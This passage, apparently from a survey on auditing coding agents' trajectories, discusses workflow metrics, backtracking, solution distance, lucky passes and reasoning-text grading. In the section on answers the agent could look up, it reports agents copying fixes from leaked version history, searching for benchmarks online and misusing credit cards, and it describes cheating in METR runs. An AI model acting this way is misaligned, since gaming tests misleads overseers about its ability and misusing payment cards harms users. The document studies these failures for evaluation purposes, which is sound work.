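The 30.53% is about what chance would produce. The three measures with published false-alarm rates each show a false difference in roughly 6% of splits. Six independent measures at that rate would show at least one false difference in 31% of splits (1 − 0.94⁶). An evaluator who checks six measures and reports the one that changed will therefore often be reporting noise. Chance is much less likely to explain a change in three or more measures at once.

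These pairs work differently but score the same, so a change in workflow between versions is not evidence of a change in ability. However, the test detects differences in workflow without measuring their size. Two agents with equal solve rates may also solve different tasks, which could itself make their workflows differ.

These workflow profiles are fairly stable. The researchers used eight features, none of which included outcomes, token counts or tool names, to profile each of 111 configurations on one half of the Python projects, then tried to recognise it on the other half. The closest match was the right configuration 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from differences in the tasks each configuration attempted. Across programming languages, where 16 configurations attempted the same tasks, the figure was 90.3%, although it fell to 56.3%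 for the hardest split of languages. The profile depends on the model, harness and settings together, so a new harness can change it even if the model stays the same.

### Across Claude Opus and GPT releases

Badertdinov and Golubev tested successive releases on 110 Python tasks from March to May 2026, using one general-purpose harness. They ran the Opus models at high reasoning effort and the GPT models at medium effort.

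| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| File reads (% of actions) | 32.3 | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| File changes (% of actions) | 12.7 | 15.9 | 16.1 | 12.9 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| Reviews of own changes (% of actions) | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
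| Edits made by Python script (% of edits) | 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 55.1 | 69.0 | 72.1 |

Runs did not get shorter in both model families. The GPT models went from 24.4 actions per run to 12.8, with nearly all of the drop in the last release. The Opus models took fewer actions for two releases, then returned to roughly their starting level. Comparing Opus 5 only with Opus 4.8 would therefore show a 43% increase in actions, while comparing it with Opus 4.6 would show almost no change.

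The published figures don't show whether the drop in actions per run from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol came from fewer retries. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about three fewer file reads and two fewer file changes per run. The remaining drop, roughly half, must be in searches, test runs, failed calls and other actions. Badertdinov and Golubev don't report repeated failures for these releases, so the table doesn't show how much of that half was repetition.

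A simpler explanation is that the newer GPT model does more with each command. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded in all five runs of one task, a fix to a library for YouTube Music, but Opus averaged 67.2 actions and Sol 11.6. In the runs that the paper excerpts, Opus limited a search to its first 20 results, while Sol read 800 lines of a file with one command. Opus averaged 25.4 exploratory calls and Sol 4.6, yet exploration made up a similar share of their actions, about 38% for Opus and 40% for Sol. Finding out which model read more of the code would require counting lines or tokens. Sol also ran fewer tests (4.6 against 6.6) but reviewed its changes about as often.

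The study also gives no solve rates for these releases on the 110 tasks, so the action counts can't be linked to a gain or loss in success. On a different benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks in a single attempt, a 40% improvement over Opus 4.8. This makes it plausible that Opus 5 is the stronger coder, but the tasks differ from the study's, and Snorkel AI ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and Opus 5 at high effort. It is unclear whether the 14 additional actions per run contributed to the improvement, especially since the link between run length and success can reverse depending on which runs one compares.

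### What higher effort adds

Reasoning effort can change the number of actions more than a new release does. GPT-5.5 took 24.2 actions at medium effort and 43.4 at the highest setting tested, with the same harness and tasks.

Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels, twice on each of the 110 tasks, to see what the agent used the additional actions for.

| Per run | Low effort | Highest effort | Difference (95% interval) |
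| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total actions | 31.3 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) |
| File changes | 5.4 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Runs that review changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% | +54.1 points (45.9 to 61.8) |
| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 5.6 | −0.5 (−5.6 to 2.5) |

Over half of the additional actions were exploring and reading. The agent also reviewed its changes more, but didn't clearly run more tests. The unproductive tail didn't grow, even though it includes any final review after the last passing test. However, the interval is wide enough to allow an increase of 2.5 actions, or about 40%.

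The paper concludes that the additional actions are not concentrated in unproductive repetition. The tail is weak evidence for that, because it covers only the end of a run. An agent could repeat a failing command ten times in the middle, then make a successful edit, and still have a short tail. The count of consecutive repeated failures would be the better test, but the effort comparison doesn't include it. The paper also describes the additional reading as wider exploration. Confirming that would require knowing whether the 12.7 additional actions opened new files or the same ones again.

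### Share of exploration and breadth

A share can rise without any additional exploration, because it also depends on everything else the agent does. In nilenso's data, reading and searching make up 57.3% of GPT-5's steps and 47.2% of Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 seems to explore more, but it made 34 such steps per run and Sonnet made 37. Sonnet's share is lower because it also took 23 verification steps per run, compared with GPT-5's three. (The order changes again if failed searches and reads count as exploration. Then GPT-5 makes 39 per run and Sonnet still 37.)

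Neither figure measures breadth. To measure it by counting distinct files, an evaluator first has to convert file paths to one form so that the same file isn't counted twice. For research questions, the equivalent is counting distinct sources. To count hypotheses, a person or a language model has to read the agent's messages and note each new explanation it proposes.

In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured breadth and repetition for agents that search a document collection. They moved the facts from each of a set of school mathematics problems into separate documents, in a collection of 32,315. The agent has to find these facts by searching, and each search returns five documents. A program sorted the documents into 250 topics by similarity and assigned each search to the nearest topic. A search is exploration if its topic is new in that run, exploitation if it stays on the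 topic of the previous search, and a revisit if it returns to a topic after leaving it.

In one run, OpenAI's o3 model had to find out how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. Its first five searches fell into topics 198, 152, 204, 109 and 204. The first four are exploration and the fifth is a revisit, so the exploration share is 80%, the revisit share is 20%, and the breadth is four topics. The revisit was useful because it found Becky's discount record, which the first search in topic 204, for financial records, had missed. That earlier search had used the word "ledger", and the revisit used different words.

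| Model | Searches per run | Topics visited | New topics (% of searches) | Revisits (% of searches) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 36% | 25% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 30% | 17% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 1.9 | 49% | 7% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.1 | 1.6 | 50% | 3% | 20% |

Llama 4 Maverick has a higher exploration share than o3 but visits about a third as many topics. It stops after about two searches, and the first search of any run always counts as new, which raises its share. The agents here have only search and reading tools, so every model would score 100% on Badertdinov and Golubev's measure, which counts all searching and reading as exploration.

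Across models, accuracy rose with the share of revisits and was only weakly related to the share of new topics. Zhu and colleagues conclude that revisiting may be a core skill. However, an agent needs at least three searches to revisit anything, so models that search for longer get more chances. Comparing only runs that reached at least three topics partly addresses this problem, and the difference remains. In those runs, 30% of o3's searches were revisits, compared with 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5% for Maverick.

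A stronger test is to make models search for longer. The researchers prompted several of them to continue whenever they tried to stop.

| Model | Searches per run | Revisits (% of searches) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 5.4 → 24.8 | 12% → 32% | 37% → 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 → 21.5 | 4% → 35% | 13% → 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.1 → 6.2 | 3% → 7% | 20% → 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.1 → 2.4 | 0.4% → 0.3% | 19% → 37% |

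Changes in revisits did not track changes in accuracy. Kimi K2's share of revisits nearly tripled while its accuracy rose three points, which could be chance on 100 problems. Qwen3-235B almost doubled its accuracy with no more revisiting than before. Returning to a source seems to help when the agent has a reason to return, but counting revisits can't show whether it had one. A new version with more revisits may have become better at identifying missing information, or it may just be searching for longer.

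### Strategy against the number of turns

For some artificial tasks, researchers can calculate how many queries a good strategy needs and compare an agent's queries with that number. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 96 small systems with hidden rules, including ciphers, circuits and simple programs. The model sends inputs and sees the outputs for a fixed number of turns, then predicts the outputs for new inputs. They tested 19 models in July and August 2025.

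Going from 10 turns to 20 and allowing a second answer to each test question raised average accuracy by more than 10% in three of the six task types: programs, circuits and puzzles. It made almost no difference for physics problems, ciphers and games. A second answer should help by itself, so the additional exploration accounts for only part of the gain. Yin and colleagues attribute the physics result mainly to poor calculation, and the cipher and game results to poor strategy.

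Withholding feedback can test whether a model adapts its queries to earlier results. In one experiment, three models explored circuits and ciphers for ten turns, either seeing each output immediately or receiving all outputs after the last turn. A good experimenter would do better with immediate outputs, because each one helps to choose the next input. The models' accuracy was about the same both ways, which is good evidence that they weren't adapting their queries much. Counting turns, searches or tokens would not have revealed this.

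The calculation of the minimum works like this. If there are H possible hidden rules and each query has Y possible outputs, an agent needs at least

log₂ H / log₂ Y

queries to be sure of the rule, because every query can at best divide the remaining possibilities by Y. Take a circuit with four inputs and eight gates, where a query shows the output of every gate, or eight bits. A gate with s possible sources has s² settings: s(s − 1) if it is an AND or OR of two sources, plus s if it is a NOT of one. The first gate has four possible sources and the eighth has eleven, which gives

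H = 4² × 5² × … × 11² ≈ 4.4 × 10¹³

or about 45 bits. At eight bits per query, the minimum is six. (Yin and colleagues put H at about 10¹² and the minimum at five, but their own formula gives the higher numbers.) Some different wirings behave identically, so an agent may need fewer queries to predict the outputs.

For a cipher that always replaces a letter with the same other letter, one query containing the whole alphabet reveals every substitution. Yet leading models commonly used all 10 or 20 turns to query single characters, and each of these queries reveals only one substitution. Using every turn is not itself a problem, because the test begins only after the last one.

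The evidence that models explore inefficiently is weaker for circuits. With immediate feedback, OpenAI's o4-mini tested a circuit with all eight inputs off, then with each input on by itself, and with one pair on. The paper calls this inefficient, but its appendix recommends the same procedure without the pair, adding further combinations for circuits whose gates feed into one another. These queries were a reasonable start, but the model still failed every test question. It may have needed to try more combinations of inputs, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the results.

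## Checking how a passing run reached its solution

Counts of searches, edits and repeats don't show whether a run deserved to pass. The agent may have found the answer in a source that wouldn't contain it in real use, taken a long detour, or submitted a fix it never tested. An audit of passing runs should first check where the answer came from, because how directly the agent worked matters little if it copied the solution.

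### Answers the agent could look up

The public test environments for SWE-bench Pro include each project's later version history, which contains the fix the agent is supposed to write. An agent that browses this history can find the answer without having memorised it in training. Gupta and colleagues removed the later history, left everything else unchanged, and retested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Sonnet 4.6 from 53.7% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 56.6%. The other ten models' scores changed by about a point or less.

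The paper reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, the figure for Opus 4.6. In its separate test of four Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell by more, dropping 14.4 points from 57.8% to 43.4%.

All three of the models that lost the most are newer versions of models that hardly used the leak, so it distorts comparisons between releases:

| Versions compared | Change with the public environment (points) | Change with later history removed (points) |
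| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | +2.9 | −3.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 → GPT-5.4 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3 | +2.1 | +1.6 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a difference below roughly 2.3 points could be chance. The gains of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the public environment are larger than that, and both disappear once the later history is gone. (Opus 4.5 also ran at a lower effort setting than Opus 4.6, which makes the newer model's loss more surprising.)

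Searching the logs for the leak gives a different estimate of its effect than removing it does. Gupta and colleagues counted the tasks on which a successful run had displayed the exact change that fixed the bug. GPT-5.4 had such runs on 5.3% of tasks, but its score fell by only 3.3 points when the history was removed, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.6 had them on 4.7% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.9 points. The search misses indirect help, such as a later change that builds on the fix. Closing the leak and running the tests again is therefore the better method when an evaluator has the resources to do it.

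None of this requires an intent to cheat, since programmers routinely consult a project's history and the prompts didn't forbid it. When the researchers instructed Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, it solved 66.8% of tasks, compared with 49.7% in the cleaned environment. These passes are still illegitimate because a project's history can't contain the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

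Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs behind their Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found agents that looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. They also found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks, so reading logs can reveal serious problems unrelated to leaked answers.

Once an evaluator finds cheating, the score depends on how they count it. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task it can complete at a set success rate) is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. An intermediate treatment gives about 71 hours. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, a far larger difference than most new releases make. Counting cheating as failure is cautious, but it can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Evaluators comparing two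 versions need to apply the same rule to both and report how many runs it affected.

### Distance from a known solution

For runs that pass honestly, Gupta and colleagues measure how directly the agent worked by comparing its code with known correct solutions after every edit. They treat each added or deleted line in a given file as one feature of a solution. The distance at time t is

D(t) = 1 − max over P of |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|

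where d(t) is the set of lines the agent has changed so far and P is the set of changed lines in one correct solution. The formula finds the solution that the agent has reproduced most fully and subtracts that share from 1. An untouched project has a distance of 1, and a complete match has a distance of 0. Extra lines don't increase the distance, so an agent pays no penalty for a harmless comment.

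The correct solutions come from the study's own runs. Its 21 main models attempted each task five times, and every successful attempt adds a reference. On SWE-bench Verified, 474 of the 500 tasks have at least one successful run, with an average of 82 per task. For the other 26, the only reference is the benchmark's official fix.

On one Django task, Opus 4.6 needed three edits. After the first, its code contained two of the six changed lines in a common solution, for a distance of 0.67. After the second it was closer to a different solution and had four of its eight lines, for a distance of 0.50. The third edit completed that solution. Suppose another agent makes a wrong turn after its first edit and goes through the distances 1.0, 0.67, 0.80, 0.50 and 0:

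| Step | Distance | Best distance so far | Backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backtracking is the current distance minus the best distance so far. It is 0.13 at the third step and zero at every other step, because by the fourth step the agent has passed its earlier best. If the fourth distance had been 0.70, backtracking there would have been 0.03, because the agent would not yet have returned to its earlier best. Across many runs, average distance likewise equals average best distance plus average backtracking.

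A simpler measure is the share of edits that increase the distance, among all edits that change it. Here it is 25%. The measure counts a small slip the same as a complete reversal.

### Backtracking and pass rates

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solve 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified. In their successful runs, average backtracking peaks at 0.014 for Opus and about three times as high, at 0.047, for Gemini. The gap is smaller for the share of edits that move away from a solution, which is 9.4% for Opus and 14.2% for Gemini. Both models write the whole fix in a single edit in most successful runs (70% for Opus and 77% for Gemini), so Gemini's higher average backtracking comes from a minority of runs.

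If higher scores came from cleaner work, backtracking should fall from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified it doesn't:

| Model | Pass rate | Edits that move away from a solution | Point in the run where average distance reaches 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 80.5% | 7.5% | 58% |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 9.4% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 9.3% | 47% |
| Opus 5 | 96.6% | 9.0% | 37% |
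| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% | 1.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.3 | 79.5% | 1.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 1.3% | 84% |

Opus gained 16 points from version 4.5 to version 5, while its backtracking rose slightly. On Deep-SWE, where the fixes are larger, the backtracking share rose from 1.2% for Opus 4.8 to 1.6% for Opus 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.5, and pass rates also rose.

This suggests that the gains don't come from less backtracking, but it isn't conclusive because the figures cover only successful runs. A newer version solves harder tasks, which may involve more wrong turns. It may also recover from mistakes that would have made the older version fail, and the backtracking in those runs then counts toward its average. Comparing the versions only on tasks that both solve would correct for the harder tasks but not for the recoveries.

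The last column shows that the newer Opus models come close to a solution earlier in the run. But it measures time as a share of the run, so a model that spends longer testing after its fix also appears to get there earlier. An agent that remembers a fix from training would also get there early. Many SWE-bench Verified fixes have been public for years, so coming close to a solution early on that benchmark is weak evidence of better problem-solving.

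Backtracking also depends heavily on the size of the fix. Gemini 3.1 Pro's backtracking share drops from 14.2% on SWE-bench Verified to 1.7% on SWE-bench Pro, even though SWE-bench Pro is harder. Undoing a one-line fix takes the distance from 0 straight back to 1, whereas a large fix grows over many edits, usually one file at a time. Backtracking figures therefore can't be compared across benchmarks.

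### When solution distance misleads

The measure compares text, so a correct solution can appear far from the references just because it uses a different variable name or places a check elsewhere. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues add each successful run's own final code to its references, so the run always ends at a distance of zero. Failed runs get no such correction, so an agent one character short of a correct solution unlike the references can appear as far from solving the task as one that never found the bug.

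When only the new version solves a task, there are also few correct solutions to compare its run with, and sometimes only the official one. These tasks often account for a gain in pass rate, so the comparison matters most for them.

A deliberate revert also counts as backtracking, so careful testing can look like a serious relapse. On a task from astropy, an astronomy library, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the correct fix 13% of the way through its run. It then undid the fix to compare the program's behaviour with and without it, and discovered a second bug in the same file. The final code fixed both bugs. Over the run, the distance went from 1 to 0, back to 1, then through 0.5 to 0.

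Gemini 3 Flash showed the same early pattern on a Django task, but this run failed, at a distance of 0.9. Its first edit matched a known correct solution, and its second replaced that with a more complicated one. The measure flags both runs for review, but someone still has to read them to tell whether the model was experimenting or made a mistake.

The replay may also miss reversals, because it reconstructs the code from editing commands and can't follow every script that rewrites a file. It assigns the missing lines of a successful run to a later step, which hides whatever happened in between. A version that edits mostly through scripts could therefore seem to backtrack less. As a cross-check, the researchers counted explicit undo commands, which make up 14.0% of edits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.7% for Opus 4.6 and almost none for the GPT models. These shares are close to the replay's figures,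 but the count would also miss a script that overwrites an earlier fix.

### Lucky passes

Solution distance measures only the code, while *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the whole sequence of actions by comparing each run with other runs that solved the same task. The study used 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all in the OpenHands harness, and 1,136 of the runs passed.

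The AgentLens tool first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, based partly on what the agent has already done. Reading a file counts as exploration at the start of a run, but as verification if the agent has already edited that file. The tool then merges five passing runs, never including the run being checked, into one map of reference paths. If two runs both search for a function and read the same file, they share the beginning of a path. If one then edits the code while the other writes a script to reproduce the bug, the path splits into two branches, and both count as good routes.

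A run receives up to 100 points. Half of them depend in equal parts on how many of the reference steps it covers and how coherently it moves between types of work. Another 40 depend on whether it includes the same types of work as the references, in a similar order and with similar steps. The last ten go to every run that passes. The coherence part is

forward / (forward + back) × (1 − r/T)

where "forward" counts moves to a later type of work, such as from reading to editing, "back" counts returns to an earlier type, r is the number of blind retries, and T is the number of all transitions. A run with six moves forward, two back and four blind retries among 12 transitions has a coherence of 6/8 × 8/12, or 0.5.

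Passing runs with at least 70 points are "ideal" (20.2% of passes), those from 47 to 70 are "solid" (69.1%), and those below 47 are "lucky" (10.7%).

| Model | Lucky passes | Pass rate (rank) | Average quality of passes (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1st) | 66.2 (2nd) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2nd) | 67.4 (1st) |
| Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3rd) | 56.7 (6th) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4th) | 56.1 (7th) |
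| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5th) | 54.7 (8th) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6th) | 58.3 (5th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7th) | 59.2 (4th) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8th) | 63.4 (3rd) |

GPT-4o moves the furthest, from eighth place to third. Its successor, GPT-4.1, scores 25 points higher but has far more lucky passes. Without lucky passes, GPT-4o scores 33.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 46.0%, which halves the gain. Of GPT-4.1's 26 lucky passes, 18 came from repeated attempts and five from long, aimless exploration, so persistence could plausibly explain part of the improvement between these two older models. The data can't show whether GPT-4.1 would have failed those tasks with fewer attempts.

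### What the lucky label covers

Most lucky passes are not the result of retrying. Sahoo and colleagues sort them into five groups:

| Group | Lucky passes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34% |
| Apparently incomplete fix | 41 | 34% |
| Short run without any check | 19 | 16% |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 | 12% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4% |

The 42 passes in the first group make up only 3.7% of all passes. Blind retries are slightly less common in lucky runs than in ideal ones (39% against 45%), but when they occur they waste more steps (11.4 against 2.7).

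The 15 valid but unusual runs lose points for not resembling the references, a weakness this scoring shares with solution distance. Removing them lowers the overall lucky share to 9.4%. The 41 "incomplete" fixes may include more such cases, because AgentLens classifies them mainly by how little they overlap with other passing runs and doesn't demonstrate bugs that the tests missed.

Some lucky passes look like recording errors. Of the 122 lucky passes, 16 come from one task based on the Python library requests. In one passing run on this task, GPT-5.3-Codex's recorded actions include a script that reproduces the bug but no edit to the library. A test for the fix shouldn't pass if the library is unchanged. Either an edit is missing from the log and the agent worked better than its score suggests, or the benchmark is flawed because unrepaired code can pass the test.

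The exact percentage also depends on the evaluator's choices. The cutoff of 47 comes from a related score, where it best separated passes from failures in a pilot study. Rebuilding the reference paths from a different selection of passing runs gave a lucky share of 8.3%. Excluding a model's own runs from its references lowered average quality for seven of the eight models, by up to 3.8 points. References built only from an old version's runs could therefore put the new version at a disadvantage.

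### Averages over easy tasks

Averaging quality scores over passing runs can favour a model that solves only easy tasks. Suppose the old version solves ten easy tasks with a quality score of 80 each. The new version solves the same ten just as well, and also solves ten hard tasks with a score of 50 each. Its average falls to 65 even though it is no worse on any task.

This suspicion applies to GPT-4o, which ranks third but passes only about a third of its runs. Sahoo and colleagues checked by comparing the models on only the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once, and the order stayed the same. Across all 47 tasks, a task's failure rate did not correlate with the quality of its passing runs. Easy tasks therefore don't seem to explain the ranking, although 22 tasks that every model can solve provide little evidence about hard ones.

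Averaging over all runs, including failures, puts GPT-4o fourth, just behind Opus 4.6. But that average includes the ten points for passing, so it again mixes quality with success. Without those points, GPT-4o returns to third. An evaluator comparing two versions can avoid much of the problem by reporting quality only on tasks both solved, weighting each task equally.

### Wasted work in successful runs

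*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that depends less on finished solutions. Its tool, TraceProbe, classifies every step as one of nine types of action and then labels the step's outcome, such as whether an edit survived to the end of the run or a later edit overwrote it. Fixed rules identify patterns such as search loops, and a second module aligns two runs to show where they diverge.

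They applied it to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, from five combinations of three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) and three models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5). Successful runs differed in how soon they reached the relevant code and in how much failed work they contained. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code fixed a bug in the testing tool pytest in ten steps, none of which failed. GLM-5 in OpenCode took 49 steps to fix the same bug, with repeated failures and recoveries.

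Both the model and the harness differ in that example, so it can't show which one caused the extra work. The full study includes pairs that share a model or a harness, which is the kind of pair an evaluator needs to compare two versions.

Shu and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs on the same tasks. Checking whether an agent opened the right file was too coarse to tell them apart, but which function it chose within the file and how it finished its work were more informative. A model version that finds the right file more often may therefore still fail at the next step. Search loops were the most consistent sign of difficulty among the patterns in single runs, but the researchers treat such patterns as clues about a whole set of runs, not as the cause of any one failure.

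### Whether the agent checked its result

A fix the agent never tested can pass the hidden tests as easily as a tested one. This matters in real use, where there may be no hidden tests to catch a mistake. In the requests task, GPT-4o located the faulty line, repaired it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped after four recorded actions. Both runs passed, but GPT-4o's received a quality score of 88 and Opus 4.6's received 33.

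Sahoo and colleagues report that 94.3% of lucky passes lacked verification, but their breakdown by group shows that 57 of the 122 runs (47%) had no verification step. The higher figure apparently includes runs that checked less than the reference runs did. An evaluator should state which definition applies, because the broader one makes missing checks look twice as common.

Opus 4.6 accounts for 17 of the 19 short runs without a check, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. In Simple Strands Agent, however, Gupta and colleagues found that the same model ran the project's tests increasingly often in the second half of a run, and that these tests made up most of its late actions. Their setup used maximum effort and a prompt that encouraged many tool calls. Whether Opus 4.6 skips checks may therefore depend on the setup, and a change of prompt between releases could produce or remove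 the habit.

Agents also differ in which tests they run. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on its own small test scripts throughout the run and ran the project's tests only near the end, yet it matched Opus 4.6's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's own script is quick to write and can target the reported bug, but if the agent has misunderstood the bug, the script will probably contain the same mistake. The project's tests can catch bugs the fix introduces elsewhere, though they often don't cover the new behaviour. A useful log therefore records which kind of test ran after the last edit and whether it passed.

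Checking alone doesn't make a run efficient. On another Django task, GPT-4.1 had fixed the bug and passed the relevant tests by step 43. It then spent 57 more steps looking through the same directories, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens for a one-line change.

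## Grading the written reasoning

GPT-4.1's log shows that the model kept searching for 57 steps after fixing the bug, but not why. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator can grade that text too. A new version might abandon fewer ideas or make fewer logical errors than the old one, which would be another form of cleaner work.

An agent's written reasoning and its actions both come from computation inside the network, which nobody can read directly. In the sympy task, the action is an edit to `kernS`, and the reasoning may be a paragraph that attributes the bug to a variable the code reads too early. Researchers can estimate parts of the computation with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal values. The reasoning, the action or the computation can improve while the other two stay the same.

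Actions can reveal a good deal without any reasoning text. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), Roig read 900 runs by three models with extended reasoning switched off. One recurring fault was guessing a database's structure instead of looking it up. A reader can tell from the log that the model guessed, but not whether it considered looking first.

### Who releases reasoning text

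Developers release a model's reasoning in full, as a summary, or not at all. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1 can read all of it. Closed models are less open to inspection. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models with readable reasoning, and only two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, were closed. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of o1 in 2024 and showed users a summary. Anthropic released the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries for most users with the Claude 4 models in May 2025.

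Reasoning text from before a switch like Anthropic's can't be fairly compared with text from after it. Suppose two versions each write 40 steps of reasoning and abandon 10 of them. The old version's text is available in full, so its measured share of abandoned steps is 25%. The new version's summary keeps 12 steps, only one of them abandoned, so its measured share is 8%. The new version looks three times as clean, although its reasoning hasn't changed. If the provider reports how many reasoning tokens a run used, that number can be compared with the length of the visible text to see whether any reasoning is missing.

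### How graders work

The most detailed method marks each step as right or wrong. If a sign error in step 2 of a solution cancels another in step 4, the final answer is right and the benchmark accepts it. Step-by-step marking finds both errors, and a grader that judges the whole chain rejects the solution. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes both levels of grading and notes that evaluators increasingly use reasoning models as judges.

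Feng and colleagues instead graded how much of the text moves the solution forward. They cut each text into chunks at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, then labelled each chunk as progress or review, using the five chunks on either side as context. Review means checking, restating or undoing earlier work.

To validate the judge, the researchers labelled 30 texts themselves, with about 40 chunks in each. The table gives shares of all characters.

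| | Judge: review | Judge: progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human: review | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Human: progress | 1.2% | 34.8% |

The judge agrees with the human labels on about 89% of the text, but its errors mostly undercount review. It misses 16% of the review text, so it estimates that review makes up 55% of all the text instead of 64%. This matters little within one model, but it could distort comparisons across versions, because a new version that phrases its checks differently might appear to check less when it doesn't.

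To measure abandoned ideas, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each text into a graph with one node per step and colour the failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes marked as failed. A step counts as failed if the model that wrote the text abandoned it, whether or not it was correct, so a confident but mistaken solution can have a fraction of zero. Every graph had valid syntax, but the researchers do not report checking the failed labels against human ones, so this measure is less well validated than the review labels.

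### What goes with correct answers

Feng and colleagues collected 16 solutions from each model for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, which would make length look harmful even if it weren't. To remove this effect, they subtracted each question's average before calculating correlations, so that they compared attempts at the same question.

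For most models, shorter attempts and attempts with less review were more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. Attempts with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models on both sets of questions.

The researchers then took 64 attempts per problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction of failed steps. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random pick. They call this causal evidence, but picking attempts this way would work just as well if failed steps were only a symptom of confusion.

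Their second experiment is an intervention. They took 240 texts that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each off after a failed branch, and let the model continue each one eight times. They then did the same with the failed branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place.

| Model and failed branch | Kept | Removed | Summarised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
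| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This is more direct evidence that failed work in the context makes further failure more likely, as Yang assumed in his model of retries. The gain probably overstates the harm in a typical text, because all 240 texts had gone wrong, and a failed branch is more likely to have misled the model in those than in texts that ended well. A summary recovered most of the benefit in three of the four cases.

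A lower failed-step fraction identifies the better attempts of one model, but it isn't a fair way to rank versions, because a new version with a lower fraction than its predecessor may just write differently. When Feng and colleagues compared the ten models' averages, they found no consistent link between accuracy and length or review, and only a partial link between accuracy and failed steps. The models' writing styles differ too much, and some models check everything twice without being less accurate.

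Short reasoning can also be a warning sign. On a set of older competition problems, picking a Qwen model's shortest attempt reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect the model had trained on these problems.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

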